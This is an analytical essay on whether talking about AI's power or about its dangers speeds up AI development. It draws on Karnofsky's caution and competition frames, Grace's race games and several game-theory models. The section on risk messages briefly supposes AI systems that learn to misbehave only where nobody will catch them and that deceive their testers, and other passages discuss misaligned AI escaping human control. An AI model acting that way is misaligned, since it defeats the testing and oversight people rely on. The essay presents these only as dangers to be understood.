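# Talking about AI's importance and talking about AI's risk: effects on the speed of AI development

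## The argument and the distinctions it depends on

AI safety advocates are researchers, writers, donors and campaigners who think advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could do catastrophic harm, possibly to the point of human extinction, and who try to persuade companies, governments and the public to act on that belief. Some of them worry that their warnings also encourage people to build AI or fund it. An advocate who wants to warn people that AI will be dangerous usually has to tell them first that it will be powerful, and some people may take in only the claim about power. This worry has led to the advice to talk less about how important AI will be and more about what could go wrong.

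The value of the advice depends on how each kind of talk affects the speed of AI development. An *importance message* is a claim that AI is or will soon be extremely powerful or consequential, with no claim about whether building it is wise. A *risk message* is a claim that AI could cause grave harm. People who have watched the field for years disagree about what effects both have had. Some think the warnings backfired, some think they helped, and some doubt they changed much.

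### Who the advocates are and what they fear

The movement began among people who wanted AI sooner. Justen's *A guide to the AI tribes* traces it to the Extropians, a techno-optimist mailing list of the 1990s. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a teenager who was prominent on the list, declared in about 1998 that his interim meaning of life was "reaching the Singularity as fast as possible" (the Singularity is the imagined point at which machine intelligence surpasses human intelligence). By 2001 he was trying to work out how to design a benevolent AI. He never found an answer that satisfied him, and he now wants the world to stop developing AI. His readers gathered on LessWrong, a web forum. Another strand of the movement came from effective altruism, which uses reason and evidence to ask how to do the most good. Its main funder, Open Philanthropy (since renamed Coefficient Giving), made AI risk an official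 cause in 2016 and has put more than $530 million into it. Justen discloses that his employer also receives money from this funder.

The movement grew in 2023, after ChatGPT made AI a subject of ordinary conversation. The Future of Life Institute, a campaigning nonprofit, published an open letter asking AI labs to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Soon afterwards, the heads of three leading AI companies, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, and many academic scientists signed a statement on the risk of extinction from AI. By April 2026, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), safety groups were approaching science presenters on YouTube to spread their message, and some wanted an immediate halt to all work on superintelligent AI.

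The same newspaper reports that most AI experts in universities and industry see no scientific support for claims of imminent danger to humanity. Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts, who has surveyed the field, put the median machine-learning researcher's estimate of the chance that AI destroys humanity at 5 to 10% in *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022). The two findings seem slightly at odds, but a person can hold both views, since a danger may be real without being imminent. Still, by the newspaper's account, the advocates who say that time is running out are in a minority.

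Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. Some definitions are stricter. The interviews with safety researchers in *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024) were about systems that can do roughly 100% of economically valuable cognitive tasks more cheaply than a human. Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual work. The Future of Life Institute later issued a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public strongly supports doing it. The Cognitive Revolution's podcast episode *Superintelligence* is about that statement. Misalignment is when an AI system pursues goals its makers did not intend.

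Advocates most fear a misaligned superintelligence. In TIME in 2023, Grace compared such a system to a species that is to humans what humans are to chimpanzees. AlgorithmWatch's *Engaging with Long term AI Risk Narratives* (2025) describes the view from the outside. By its account, advocates believe that human extinction or subjugation is a concrete possibility that dwarfs every other problem. They also believe people have to prevent it in advance, because a superintelligent opponent would respond too quickly and cleverly for anyone to beat.

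Because the danger must be prevented before it exists, advocates have to ask people to worry about a system nobody has built. A listener who pictures a somewhat better search engine will find talk of extinction absurd, so advocates first have to convince people that AI could become far more capable than that.

### Karnofsky's story

In the January 2023 post *Spreading messages to help with the most important century* on his blog Cold Takes, Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy and later joined Anthropic, described how an attempt to raise concern about AI risk can instead speed up AI development. In his story, which he called simplified, an advocate wants a friend to care about AI risk. She plans to tell him that AI could be enormously powerful within their lifetimes, and that building it too quickly or carelessly could be dangerous. He won't care about the danger unless he believes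 AI could be that powerful, so she starts with that point, which is also the easier one to understand. He accepts it before he has taken in the danger, decides that people or countries he likes had better build powerful AI first, and goes to help them do it as fast as possible.

The harm occurs when the friend acts on the belief that AI is powerful before he understands that it is dangerous. If the danger were as easy to grasp as the power, he would leave the conversation understanding both, and this harm would not arise. The argument also assumes that the friend can influence AI development. A listener with no money, technical skill or public office may draw the same conclusion and have no effect, so the choice of audience matters a great deal. Karnofsky worries most about people in and around governments, especially national security officials, whose culture he sees as preoccupied with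 staying ahead of other countries.

He says he has seen something like the story happen in "multiple significant instances", and that he shouldn't give examples. He was well placed to see them, but nobody else can check his testimony, and the story by itself shows only that the mechanism is possible.

Karnofsky describes the friend's mistake with two terms he introduced in 2021 in Cold Takes' *How to make the best of the most important century?*. In the *caution frame*, the main question is whether a rush to build AI leaves everyone worse off, either because misaligned AI defeats humanity or because people race one another for power and lock in their own values. In the *competition frame*, the main question is who builds powerful AI first. The friend heard an argument for caution but adopted the competition frame. Someone in the caution frame will want to build trust between the major powers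 and discourage governments and investors from pouring money into AI research. Someone in the competition frame will want to speed up the countries or labs that seem most likely to use AI well.

According to the 2023 story, competition would win by default because it is the easier idea to understand. The 2021 essay gives more reasons. People get more excited about helping good guys beat bad guys than about avoiding a bad outcome that has no villain, and they are overconfident about who the good guys are. Speeding up a favoured lab is lucrative and exciting work, while urging restraint is neither. People also find it easy to fear falling behind a frightening rival, while misaligned AI is abstract and reminds them of *The Terminator*.

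These are one observer's impressions of human psychology, not measurements, but if they are right, the problem is worse than the story suggests. Better explanation could make the danger less abstract, but it wouldn't remove the attraction of the money or the excitement, so a friend who understood the danger perfectly might still go and build AI.

The AI safety movement itself shows some sign of this. In *Which side of the AI safety community are you in?*, Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, complains that people who identify with the AI safety community have split into two camps. One believes superintelligence is inevitable, so their own company or country should build it first, and safely. The other believes nobody should race to build it. Tegmark favors restraint, so the racers may not accept his description of them. But if he is even roughly right, many people have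 heard the whole warning and still adopted the competition frame.

Karnofsky takes both frames seriously and doesn't treat competition as simply a mistake. He notes that neither frame always favors the same speed. Someone who cares mainly about caution might want to move fast now, so that one country gains a lead long enough to take its time later. The choice between caution and competition depends largely on how hard it is to build AI that does what its makers intend. In an informal survey he cites of about 117 people working on long-term AI risk, some put the chance that alignment failures drastically worsen the future below 5%, and others put it above 95%. Someone near the bottom of that range has much less reason to choose caution.

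### Messages that are risky alone

Karnofsky would rather people did not spread two kinds of message in isolation, or at least has mixed feelings about it. One is the general message that AI is going to be hugely important, and soon. He objects to it for the reason given above.

The other is danger without an explanation, so he does not hold that talking about importance is always harmful and talking about risk is always safe. Calling a thing dangerous usually implies that it is powerful, so a listener can draw the same conclusion from "AI could be a threat to the world" as from "AI will change everything". A vague warning is also easy to stop believing. Suppose people hear only that AI misbehaves, and then embarrassing incidents become rarer as companies improve their training. The public may decide that the problem has gone away and call for development at full speed, when the systems have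 actually learned to misbehave only where nobody will catch them. People who understood from the start that an AI system might deceive its testers would be slower to relax.

The 2023 extinction statement, published four months after Karnofsky's post, is a clear example of unexplained danger. Undark prints the full statement, a single sentence that begins "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" and names pandemics and nuclear war as comparable risks. It contains no explanation of how AI would cause extinction. This presumably made it easier for people with different theories of the danger to sign the same text. It also left readers to supply their own theory, and one that comes readily to mind is that a hostile country will get AI first.

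Karnofsky's remedy is for listeners to understand the problem well enough to hold their own in a detailed argument, and he took precautions in his own writing to that end. Grace doubts that people need to understand a field that well to slow it down. She argues that public dislike held back genetic engineering without the public having to learn how it works, and that clumsy regulation often delays things, usually by accident. Karnofsky and Grace may have different listeners in mind. A voter with a crude fear of AI can hardly start a lab, but an official or investor with the same fear can do a lot to speed up or slow down AI development.

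### Danger to the builder and danger from rivals

Risk messages come in two kinds, which disagree about where the harm comes from:

- *Danger to the builder*: "Nobody knows how to control a superintelligent AI, so whoever builds one, us included, could lose control of it and die with everyone else."
- *Danger from rivals*: "If China has superintelligent AI before we do, it will be able to dictate terms to us."

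Someone who believes the sentence about China has a reason to hurry, because the harm falls on whoever comes second, while someone who expects the builder to lose control has a reason to hold back, because coming first only means that the disaster starts at home. Karnofsky draws the same contrast and says the possibility that AI could harm its own builders makes "a case for moving slowly and working together".

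Grace makes this argument most forcefully. She argues that for anyone who thinks misaligned AI means near-certain death, the fact that others are building it is no reason to race. She compares this to eating sand, which the whole world avoids without a treaty or enforcement because nearly everyone can see that it's a bad idea. If AI is that dangerous, spreading good information could achieve most of what an international agreement would. More recently, *AI as a Trojan horse race* (Grace 2026) compares the race to rival cities that each rush to haul a wooden horse through their own gates before their enemies do the same, without knowing whether it holds treasure or soldiers. Tegmark's shorter version is "this isn't an arms race, it's a suicide race", which a commenter on Madhav's summary of Tegmark's case for halting AI development recommends as an answer to people who say that America must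 not fall behind China.

The contrast between danger to the builder and danger from rivals is sharpest when death is nearly certain, which most people don't believe. Someone who thinks disaster is only possible, and that he is more careful than his rivals, can accept everything in the message about danger to the builder and still race. In TIME, Grace fairly described the argument that if a safer lab pauses, the future may end up in the hands of a more reckless one, for example in China. Such a listener turns danger to the builder into danger from rivals, though he fears their carelessness rather than their malice. Karnofsky summarizes the government version as "If AI is dangerous, we’ve gotta build it first." So advocates can't be sure that an audience will hear the kind of danger they chose to describe.

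### Three separate claims

The advice to stress risk rests on three claims, and any one of them could be false while the others are true:

1. Importance messages speed AI development up.
2. Risk messages do not.
3. Advocates can deliver risk messages without delivering importance messages too.

Grace uses "slowing AI" to mean any fall in the general rate of progress, any shift of effort from more dangerous work to less dangerous work, or any halt to a category of research until its safety is clear. Speeding up is the reverse. Talk can affect speed by drawing in money, recruits and state programmes. It can also work through disapproval, which she describes as trickling down into job choices, lab policies and national laws. An opinion alone doesn't change the speed of development, but someone who tells a pollster that AI frightens him may later vote for a candidate who will slow it.

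Evidence for one of the claims is not evidence for the others. If a founder says that a book about AI's promise made him start his company, his account supports the claim that importance messages speed AI up. It doesn't show whether a book about AI's dangers would have stopped him or also led him to start it. If people in an experiment favour stricter rules after reading a warning, the result is evidence about the effect of risk messages, at least on attitudes. But if the warning opened with two paragraphs on how capable AI will soon be, the experiment doesn't show whether an advocate could leave those paragraphs out.

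A weaker version of the claim that risk messages do not speed up AI development is that they speed it up less than importance messages do. The weaker version would be enough for an advocate who has to say something and is choosing what, but not for one who is deciding whether to speak at all, because a warning that speeds up AI development even slightly is worse, on this one measure, than silence.

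Karnofsky's own reasoning suggests that an advocate can't completely separate AI's risk from its importance when the audience is new to the subject, because the friend has to believe in the power before he can care about the danger. The advocate might instead tie the two so closely that the friend never holds the first without the second. Separating them is easier with an audience that already expects AI to be powerful, since the advocate can go straight to the danger and add little to what they believe about the power. It may therefore have been impossible with a government minister in 2015 but be possible with the same minister today.

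None of the three claims is about whether faster development has been worth its downsides. Karnofsky, for example, accepts that without any effort to raise awareness, there might have been more time before dangerous AI arrived, but he thinks that world would still have been worse.

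## What simple models say about when a message speeds AI up

In Karnofsky's story on Cold Takes, the friend sets out to build AI because he has learned about its potential rewards but not yet its risks. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what other people choose, offers a rough way to estimate how likely he would have to think a disaster was before building AI stopped seeming worthwhile. It can also show what happens when the warning meant to stop him makes the rewards look bigger too.

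### Three games

When Grace wrote her 2022 essay, people worried about AI mostly dismissed the idea of slowing it down, in her experience. She built three small games to test the usual objection, that AI is an arms race and nobody can risk stopping. In each game, two players choose whether to build, and building costs one unit. In the arms race, a player who ends up with more weapons than the other takes everything the other has, worth ten units. In the suicide race, everything is destroyed if either player builds, so both lose ten units and a builder also loses the unit spent. In the third game, there is a 50% chance of disaster if either player builds, and the arms race rules apply if the world survives, so the payoffs are the averages of those in the other two games.

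| | Arms race | Suicide race | 50% chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither builds | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 |
| Only you build | 9 / −10 | −11 / −10 | −1 / −10 |
| Only the other player builds | −10 / 9 | −10 / −11 | −10 / −1 |
| Both build | −1 / −1 | −11 / −11 | −6 / −6 |

Each cell gives your payoff and then the other player's. In the arms race, you do better by building no matter what the other player does. You get 9 instead of 0 if they hold back, and −1 instead of −10 if they build. Both players reason this way, so both build and get −1, when they could have had 0 by both holding back. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. In the suicide race, building is always the worse choice.

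In the 50% game, as Grace puts it, you want to do whatever the other player is doing. If the other player holds back, you lose 1 on average by building and nothing by holding back. If the other player builds, you lose 6 by building too and 10 by holding back. Two players can therefore both stop without a treaty forcing them to if they trust each other, but they will both build if they don't.

*The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, which credits Grace with the point, criticizes public discussion for still mostly assuming the arms race. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) rejects the case for racing, which it sets out as a prisoner's dilemma, and cautions readers to trust only the order of the payoffs in such tables, not their sizes.

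The pattern also holds in a much more careful model. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), two firms choose at every moment how fast to advance, while safety knowledge improves at a fixed pace. Whenever the leading firm is ahead of safety knowledge, both firms risk a disaster that ends their profits for good. The firms can race, or they can pace, meaning that the leader may stop and wait for safety knowledge to catch up. Of these two, only racing is an equilibrium (neither firm gains by changing its strategy alone) when the risk is low, only pacing is when the risk is high, and both are when it is in between. The firms care only about profit, and Fudenberg and Koh note that restraint would be easier to sustain if firms also cared about the harm to everyone else.

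A warning can therefore reverse one listener's choice and leave another's unchanged, depending on how close each already was to switching.

### How a warning can make building more attractive

Grace's games are easy to extend to messages. The extension here is an illustration and not her own work, and its numbers are invented. Let V be the prize for building AI alone, L the loss in a disaster, and p the chance of disaster that the listener believes in. Building still costs 1. A listener who builds while the other side holds back can expect

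(1 − p)V − pL − 1

and holding back gives him 0, so building is worthwhile only when p is below (V − 1)/(V + L).

Suppose instead that the rival will build regardless of what he does. If he joins in, nobody wins the prize and his expected value is −pL − 1. If he holds back, the rival takes V from him unless disaster comes first, so his expected value is −(1 − p)V − pL. The expected loss from disaster, pL, is the same either way and doesn't affect his choice, so joining is better whenever p is below 1 − 1/V. With V and L both at 10, as in Grace's games, he should start building only if p is below 0.45, but he should join a rival who is building if p is below 0.9.

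| What the listener believes | V | L | p | Payoff from building alone | Gain from joining a rival instead of holding back |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before any message | 10 | 10 | 0.1 | 7 | 8 |
| AI is more dangerous than he thought | 10 | 10 | 0.5 | −1 | 4 |
| AI is a bigger prize than he thought | 30 | 10 | 0.1 | 25 | 26 |
| Both of these | 30 | 10 | 0.5 | 9 | 14 |
| Both, and a disaster would also be three times as bad | 30 | 30 | 0.5 | −1 | 14 |

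A warning that raises only p works as the advocate hopes, because the payoff from building alone falls from 7 to −1. But if the same warning also convinces the listener that the prize, V, is three times as large, the payoff rises from 7 to 9, and he is keener to build than before even though he now thinks disaster is five times as likely. A smaller rise in V can also make the warning fail. With p at 0.5, building alone is worthwhile once V passes 12, and more attractive than it was before the warning once V passes 26.

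Karnofsky's friend is in the third row. If the advocate had started with the danger and the friend had left before she got to the prize, he would be in the second row. Karnofsky tried a similar order in his own writing. He says on Cold Takes that his series on AI raised the problem of misaligned AI in two pieces before it discussed how soon such AI might arrive.

The perverse result depends on the listener believing that more powerful AI means a bigger prize (V) but not a worse disaster (L). If L triples along with V, the payoff from building alone goes back to −1. A less careful listener may raise only V, but a careful one would probably raise both, because the power that makes AI valuable also makes it dangerous if someone misuses it or no one controls it.

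When V and L are both far larger than the cost of building, the threshold for building alone is roughly V/(V + L), which depends on how bad a disaster would be compared with how good winning would be. Someone who thinks extinction would be ten times as bad as winning would be good should not start building if they put the chance of disaster above about 9%. The median answer in Grace's survey of machine-learning researchers is close to that threshold.

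### What changes when a rival is building

The last column of the table is more discouraging for advocates, because in every row the listener gains by joining a rival who is building. Telling him that the disaster would be worse than he imagined doesn't change this, since L has dropped out of the calculation. He will hold back only if he believes the disaster is more likely, and with V at 10 that means more than 90% likely.

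Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, reaches the same condition from a model of two players deciding when to deploy AGI, and calls it the cancellation effect. Both players suffer the disaster whoever causes it, so its size doesn't affect whether they should go first. Tan also describes a "suicide region", in which players deploy even though they expect to lose by it. A worse disaster enlarges this region by turning more of the deployments that would have happened anyway into expected losses, without making anyone deploy sooner.

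Tan sees this happening in 2024 and 2025, when the race between the United States and China accelerated while researchers were warning of the dangers. That fits the model, but it is weak evidence that warnings speed AI up. In the basic model, warnings about the size of the disaster have no effect on when anyone deploys.

The cancellation also depends on two strong assumptions. The first is that the rival will go ahead regardless. Tan contrasts this with a 2025 model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, which covers the decision before the race begins. In that model, mutual restraint can hold if the harm from misalignment exceeds the advantage of moving first. The second assumption is that a second builder adds no danger. If each builder instead has an independent 50% chance of causing a disaster, the chance is 75% when both build. With V at 10, joining is then worthwhile only if L is below 16. The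 size of the disaster matters again, and a listener who thinks extinction is far worse than losing a race has a reason to stay out even if his rival won't.

Most listeners don't know what their rivals will do. In Grace's 50% game, it pays to build if you think the chance that the other player will build is above one in five. The two kinds of risk message move this tipping point in opposite directions:

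- *Danger from rivals.* Suppose a listener comes to think that losing to the rival would cost him 30 and not 10. He should now build if he sees more than a one in fifteen chance that the rival will.
- *Danger to the builder.* Suppose he comes to think that the chance of disaster is 80% and not 50%, whoever builds. He should now hold back unless he is at least seven-eighths sure that the rival will build.

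A message about danger from rivals may also make a developer think a rival is more likely to build, which pushes him further toward building.

In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) model two unequal states that choose between racing towards superintelligence and pausing. They find four kinds of situation. Both states pause if they think losing control would be bad enough, and both race if they fear the other's victory more than losing control. Between these two is a situation in which each state will pause if it trusts the other to pause. In the fourth, which arises because the states are unequal, the leader pauses because it fears catastrophe and is likely to win anyway, while the state that is behind races because it sees a small chance to overtake. In that situation, a warning that both states believe equally could restrain only the leader.

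Importance messages do harm in this model through an effect that is absent from the simpler games. Roussel and colleagues find that states race more readily when they are confident that superintelligence can be built, because doubt makes each state less sure that a sprint would win. An advocate who insists that superintelligence is certainly coming may therefore encourage racing without mentioning its value. States in the model also race more readily when the winner's advantage is larger. The paper is a preprint, and two of its seven authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for the kind of moratorium that the paper defends.

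In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) roughly estimates how much competition for a commercial prize speeds AI up. The model follows AI labs from the point where AI automates machine-learning engineering to the point where it surpasses human scientists in every field. Three competing labs take 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. If arriving early counts half as much towards winning the prize, they take about 29 months and the chance of catastrophe falls to 49%. Under a common limit chosen to suit all the labs jointly, they take 69 months and the chance of catastrophe falls to 6%.

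These figures describe a scenario, not a forecast. Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from an outside group's worked example, then set the strength of the contest so that the labs in the model would race at the assumed speed. The finding that the contest explains most of the racing therefore follows largely from these assumptions. The comparison is still useful for judging messages, because "whoever gets there first wins everything" is a claim about how much arriving early matters. In this model, believing that claim makes labs hurry even if nobody's estimate of the prize has changed.

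### A few listeners who build

A message can make an audience more worried about AI's danger on average and still lead some listeners to start AI companies. Suppose Anna and Ben could each found one. Both start with V and L at 10 and p at 0.5, and each expects the other to hold back, so neither builds. Then they hear a talk about AI's power and its dangers. Both raise V to 14. Anna raises p to 0.6, while Ben isn't convinced by the part about danger and stays at 0.5. Ben can now expect to gain 1 by building alone, so he builds. Anna is more worried than she was, but with Ben building and V at 14, she does better by building too unless her p is above about 0.93, so she also starts a company.

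*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) uses the term "unilateralist's curse" for the possibility that the least cautious developer determines the outcome for everyone. It cites a 2020 survey that counted 72 research programmes on artificial general intelligence in 37 countries, several of them run by people who dismissed safety concerns. With that many groups able to try, a message can start a project by exciting just one of them, but to prevent a project it has to persuade nearly all of them.

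A new company may also make the existing ones hurry. In Gan's main scenario, two labs take about 28 months, three take 18 and four take under 15, because each extra lab is another rival to take the prize from. This result depends on how danger is divided among the labs in the model. If every lab adds a fixed amount of danger, the others can slow down when a new one arrives, though the total chance of catastrophe still rises in the cases Gan calculated. One lab's restraint has less effect on its rivals, which slow only part of the way when it adopts the slow pace that would suit them all. By this reckoning, a listener who founds a lab can speed AI up more than a lab that heeds the warning can slow it down.

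Advocates could also benefit from having only a few people to persuade. Grace guessed that convincing the ten most relevant leaders of AI labs that the danger deserves priority would get "a decent slow-down", though she admitted she had little evidence for this. Gan's result suggests that convincing them together would help a great deal.

### Listeners who trust themselves to be careful

So far p has been the same whoever builds, but a listener who thinks he is more careful than his rivals will assign himself a lower p. This gives him an extra reason to race, which Tan calls the "saviour premium". It equals the loss in a disaster, L, multiplied by the difference between the rival's chance of causing one and his own. If he thinks his own chance is 30% and his rival's is 50%, beating the rival is worth 2 more to him than the prize alone when L is 10, and 20 more when L is 100.

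For this listener, the size of the disaster no longer cancels out, and it counts in favour of racing. The more vividly an advocate describes extinction, the more reason the listener has to race. To change his mind, the advocate would have to persuade him that his precautions are not much better than his rival's, which is a different and less welcome message than "AI could kill everyone".

Grace's more complex race model still gives such a person some reason to hold back. Two players each divide their effort between safety and capability. Working more on capability raises a player's chance of building AGI first, and part of each player's safety work also helps the other. In one of her examples, an AI that nobody has made safe has a 7% chance of causing doom and another 7% chance of permanently locking in mediocre values. Your rival is somewhat more likely than you to misuse a victory and is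 spending all their effort on capability. If you do the same, you have an even chance of winning. If you spend all your effort on safety, you are sure to lose, but half of your safety work reaches the rival.

The best choice in the model is still to put everything into safety, even though that sounds like a case for racing. Raising the rival's system to half its possible safety is worth more than an even chance of winning with an unsafe system of your own. This result depends on the rival using your research. Grace says the model probably isn't very good, and concludes from it only that the choice between faster and slower is sensitive to many plausible assumptions.

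In an earlier race model by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2016), competitors also choose how careful to be. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) explains that each competitor sets a safety level between 0 and 1, which is its probability of avoiding disaster if it wins. Cutting safety improves a competitor's chance of winning and gives the others a reason to cut theirs. According to Roussel and colleagues, the model also shows that competitors cut safety more when they know too much about one another's progress, so news of how close a rival has come might be dangerous by itself.

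Fudenberg and Koh find nearly the opposite. In their model, restraint is harder to sustain when firms can hide their internal progress, because a firm that cheats can build a larger lead before its rival responds. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's competitors choose once and cannot respond to each other, while Fudenberg and Koh's firms watch each other and adjust. Since real companies do adjust, openness about progress probably helps restraint more than the older model implies, as long as someone wants restraint in the first place.

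### Listeners who have already heard

A message can raise V only for someone who doesn't already think the prize is enormous. Take a listener who starts with V at 30, L at 10 and p at 0.1. Building alone is then worth 25 to him, and a warning that raises p to 0.5 lowers this to 9. The newcomer in the table could have heard the same warning, and he ended up with the same beliefs. But his payoff rose from 7 to 9, because he also learned about the prize.

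If this is right, warnings become safer as AI's importance becomes common knowledge. Fudenberg and Koh recount that in September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive called for a slower pace of AI development and the leaders of several rival companies voiced support. Those executives already knew how much there was to gain from AI, but a finance minister or an heir to a fortune may not.

One objection rests on the concept of an attention hazard, which Bostrom (2011) defines in *Information Hazards* as a risk created by drawing attention to a potent idea, even one that is already known. His main example is an enemy looking for a way to do harm. The enemy has countless possible weapons to consider, and defenders who constantly talk about viruses narrow his search. Advocates who call AI the most powerful technology of all similarly narrow the search for an investor or a defence ministry choosing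 among many technologies.

Bostrom says it is a mistake to think an idea can do no further harm once it is public, because more discussion makes the idea more salient. A minister may have known for years that AI matters and still act only after a week of headlines. In terms of the illustration, the headlines made him use the V he already had.

This weakens the case that importance messages have become harmless, but Bostrom does not try to measure how common or serious such harms are. He also does not recommend silence as a safe alternative. He writes that clumsy attempts to suppress an idea often backfire, because an adversary who notices them infers that the idea is valuable. Risk messages also lose their effect with repetition. Someone who has already settled on a p of 0.5 will not become more cautious when he hears the same warning again, though it may remind him of the danger when he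 has to decide.

### What the models leave out

Grace says of her three games that "all these parameters are made up", noting for example that human extinction is not ten times as bad as the research costs of powerful AI. The choice of values matters more for joining a race than for starting one. If the prize is worth a thousand times the cost of building, the value of p above which joining a rival stops being worthwhile rises from 0.9 to 0.999, and almost no honest warning could put p that high. If a second builder adds danger and extinction is a thousand times worse than losing, even a small p is enough to deter him from joining. The same algebra can therefore support despair or optimism about warnings, depending on values that nobody knows.

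Builders may also collect the prize before the disaster arrives. Grace mentions people who care a great deal about a chance at scientific success and less about a stretch of the future. For someone like that, building alone is worth V − pL − 1, because he keeps his prize even if things later go wrong. With V and L at 10, he gains by building at any p below 0.9, compared with the earlier threshold of 0.45. A company founder who can sell shares next year is in much the same position. Karnofsky observes that building AI is lucrative and exciting, and builders can enjoy those rewards before anyone knows whether the machine is safe.

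People also don't always act on their incentives. Grace returned to this in April 2026, comparing AI companies to chess champions who play hard at an event where all the prizes are for checkers. Companies' haste doesn't show that haste is good for them, just as the champions' play doesn't make the event a chess tournament. In her 2022 essay, Grace suspected that the idea of a "race" sticks in people's minds even when the real incentives don't fit it. If so, calling AI a race could speed it up without changing anyone's V, L or p, because people hurry when they think they're in a race.

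The games also leave out voters and regulators. People who can't build AI may still help elect a government that raises the cost of building from 1 to 20. If V is 10, a cost of 20 would stop both players at any p, including the player who doesn't believe in the danger.

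## How AI safety advocates changed what they say

Voters can make AI harder to build only if someone warns them about it. For most of the movement's history, AI safety advocates spoke mainly to researchers, donors and officials, and made little effort to reach voters. Since 2023, many have taken their case to the public in much blunter language. Their essays, strategy papers and open letters are good evidence of their hopes, their fears and how they chose their words, but not of what their audiences did in response.

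### Why many advocates avoided the public

Advocates thought they should work as quietly as possible because public or political attention might set off a race to superintelligence, according to *The AI safety movement needs normies*, a 2026 article in Transformer, a publication that covers AI. A journalist wrote this account long afterwards, and in earlier years advocates themselves wrote more about other reasons for working quietly.

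When Open Philanthropy made AI risk a priority in 2016, Karnofsky warned in *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence* that publicity could lead to crude or inaccurate media coverage, which he believed had already happened to some degree. He thought this coverage could push governments to regulate too early, and that AI researchers who opposed regulation could become hostile to any discussion of risk. He mentioned races only because institutions racing to deploy powerful AI might skip precautions, and he didn't suggest that publicity would start a race.

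Karnofsky feared that loud warnings would slow AI down too soon. He thought regulation would probably be unhelpful at the time, partly because it could slow down AI systems that posed few risks and did a lot of good.

Someone who believes that publicity about AI's power could start a race has a reason to keep that belief private, so its absence from a public document doesn't prove that nobody held it. But in the same document, the funder estimated at least a 10% chance that AI would bring a change comparable to the industrial revolution within 20 years. A funder who was very worried about drawing attention to AI's importance would presumably have hesitated to publish that estimate.

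The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that Yudkowsky co-founded in 2000, feared that its research could speed up AI. In 2018 it decided to keep most new results internal unless it had a specific reason to release them. The forum post *I Would Have Solved Alignment* attributes this decision to concern about advancing AI capabilities. Withholding a technical result that might help someone build a better system is very different from withholding a warning about AI's risks. MIRI says it rarely addressed the public because it spent most of its time on alignment research, which is work on making AI pursue the goals its makers intend, and on reaching people who might do such research.

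The fear of alienating AI researchers is much better documented. In Astral Codex Ten Podcast's *The Broader Fossil Fuel Community* (2022), the blogger Scott Alexander imagined oil companies and environmental activists going to the same parties, and said AI safety already worked this way. Two of the biggest safety teams were inside DeepMind and OpenAI, the two biggest companies trying to make AI more capable. One objection Grace had heard to slowing AI down was that it would betray friends at these companies. She quoted the researcher Steven Byrnes, who expected that a push for regulation would fail and would make AI researchers see safety people as "enemies, morons, weirdos, Luddites, whatever". Yudkowsky worried that spreading fear would alienate the top labs.

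Other advocates feared that nobody would take them seriously. MIRI's communications manager recalled in 2024 that several people had advised her to "hoard status and credibility points" and not spend any on being weird.

Grace used her games to test the arms race objection to restraint by one side. People can accept that objection without thinking that warnings cause races. The fear that talk itself would encourage a race is clearest in what Karnofsky wrote in 2023 about his own work.

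### Karnofsky's four precautions

In 2021 Karnofsky published "The Most Important Century", a series of posts arguing that AI could make this the most important century in human history. He had two reasons for spreading this importance message despite his worries. He thought people needed to accept it before they could understand AI risk or do useful work on it, and he wanted critics to show him what he had got wrong. On Cold Takes he later listed the precautions he took:

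- *The title.* It names a century, a time frame he expected to be less exciting to the people he worried about than to the people he wanted to attract.
- *The order.* Besides putting misaligned AI before timelines, he wrote at length about the dangers of thinking too much about competition and too little about caution.
- *The ending.* The last piece argued against being too "action-oriented".
- *The promotion.* He accepted podcast invitations but didn't seek them out, because he thought people who were already interested would treat the subject in more depth.

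A comparison he draws in the same post helps explain the choice of title. He thinks the right reply to "This could be a billion-dollar company!" is "Woohoo, let's GO for it!", but news that this could be the most important century should leave people feeling slightly sick and needing to sit down. He was trying to tell readers that AI was enormously important in words that wouldn't appeal to an entrepreneur.

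The series combines an importance message with a message about danger to the builder, but its order and ending can help only people who read it. People who see just the title, or hear about the series from a friend who remembers only the exciting part, get the importance message alone. Karnofsky's limited promotion reduces this problem because fewer people hear about the series, but if every advocate did the same, few people would hear a warning. Karnofsky writes that he doesn't "claim to be sure I got all the tradeoffs right".

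In 2023 he advised talking to people repeatedly, in detail, and preferably within an existing relationship, because few communicators can get subtle ideas across in what he called "viral blasts". He thought it could be counterproductive to shout that nothing matters more than AI, or that governments should ban its development. Other advocates were soon telling the public something close to the second message.

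### The turn of 2022 and 2023

Grace's December 2022 essay challenged the reluctance to slow AI down and the belief that ordinary people could not be persuaded. She agreed with another writer that slowing AI down was under a "quasi-taboo", although advocates did approve of not speeding it up. She argued that campaigning would not betray friendly AI researchers, because they presumably didn't want to destroy the world and about half of those who had answered surveys were more pessimistic than she was. She added that plenty of people outside the AI safety community could do the campaigning.

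Grace wrote that convincing people "doesn't seem that hard". She reported that she couldn't remember ever having trouble discussing AI risk with strangers, including many Uber drivers. A makeup artist at a cosmetics shop "gave an extended rant about the dangers of advanced AI". She guessed that the most stubborn sceptics were intellectuals close to the debate, especially on Twitter, and that most people had never heard the arguments.

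Conversations like these are weak evidence, because strangers are often polite and Grace couldn't see what any of them did afterwards. She also noted that many people from AI safety, who presumably already thought AI was risky, had gone to work on making AI more capable, and that some of them ran organisations that do so. She counted this as evidence that people can be persuaded. Their careers suggest that people can come to believe in the danger, but also show that this belief doesn't always stop them from building AI. An advocate who wants to slow AI down needs listeners to change what they do as well.

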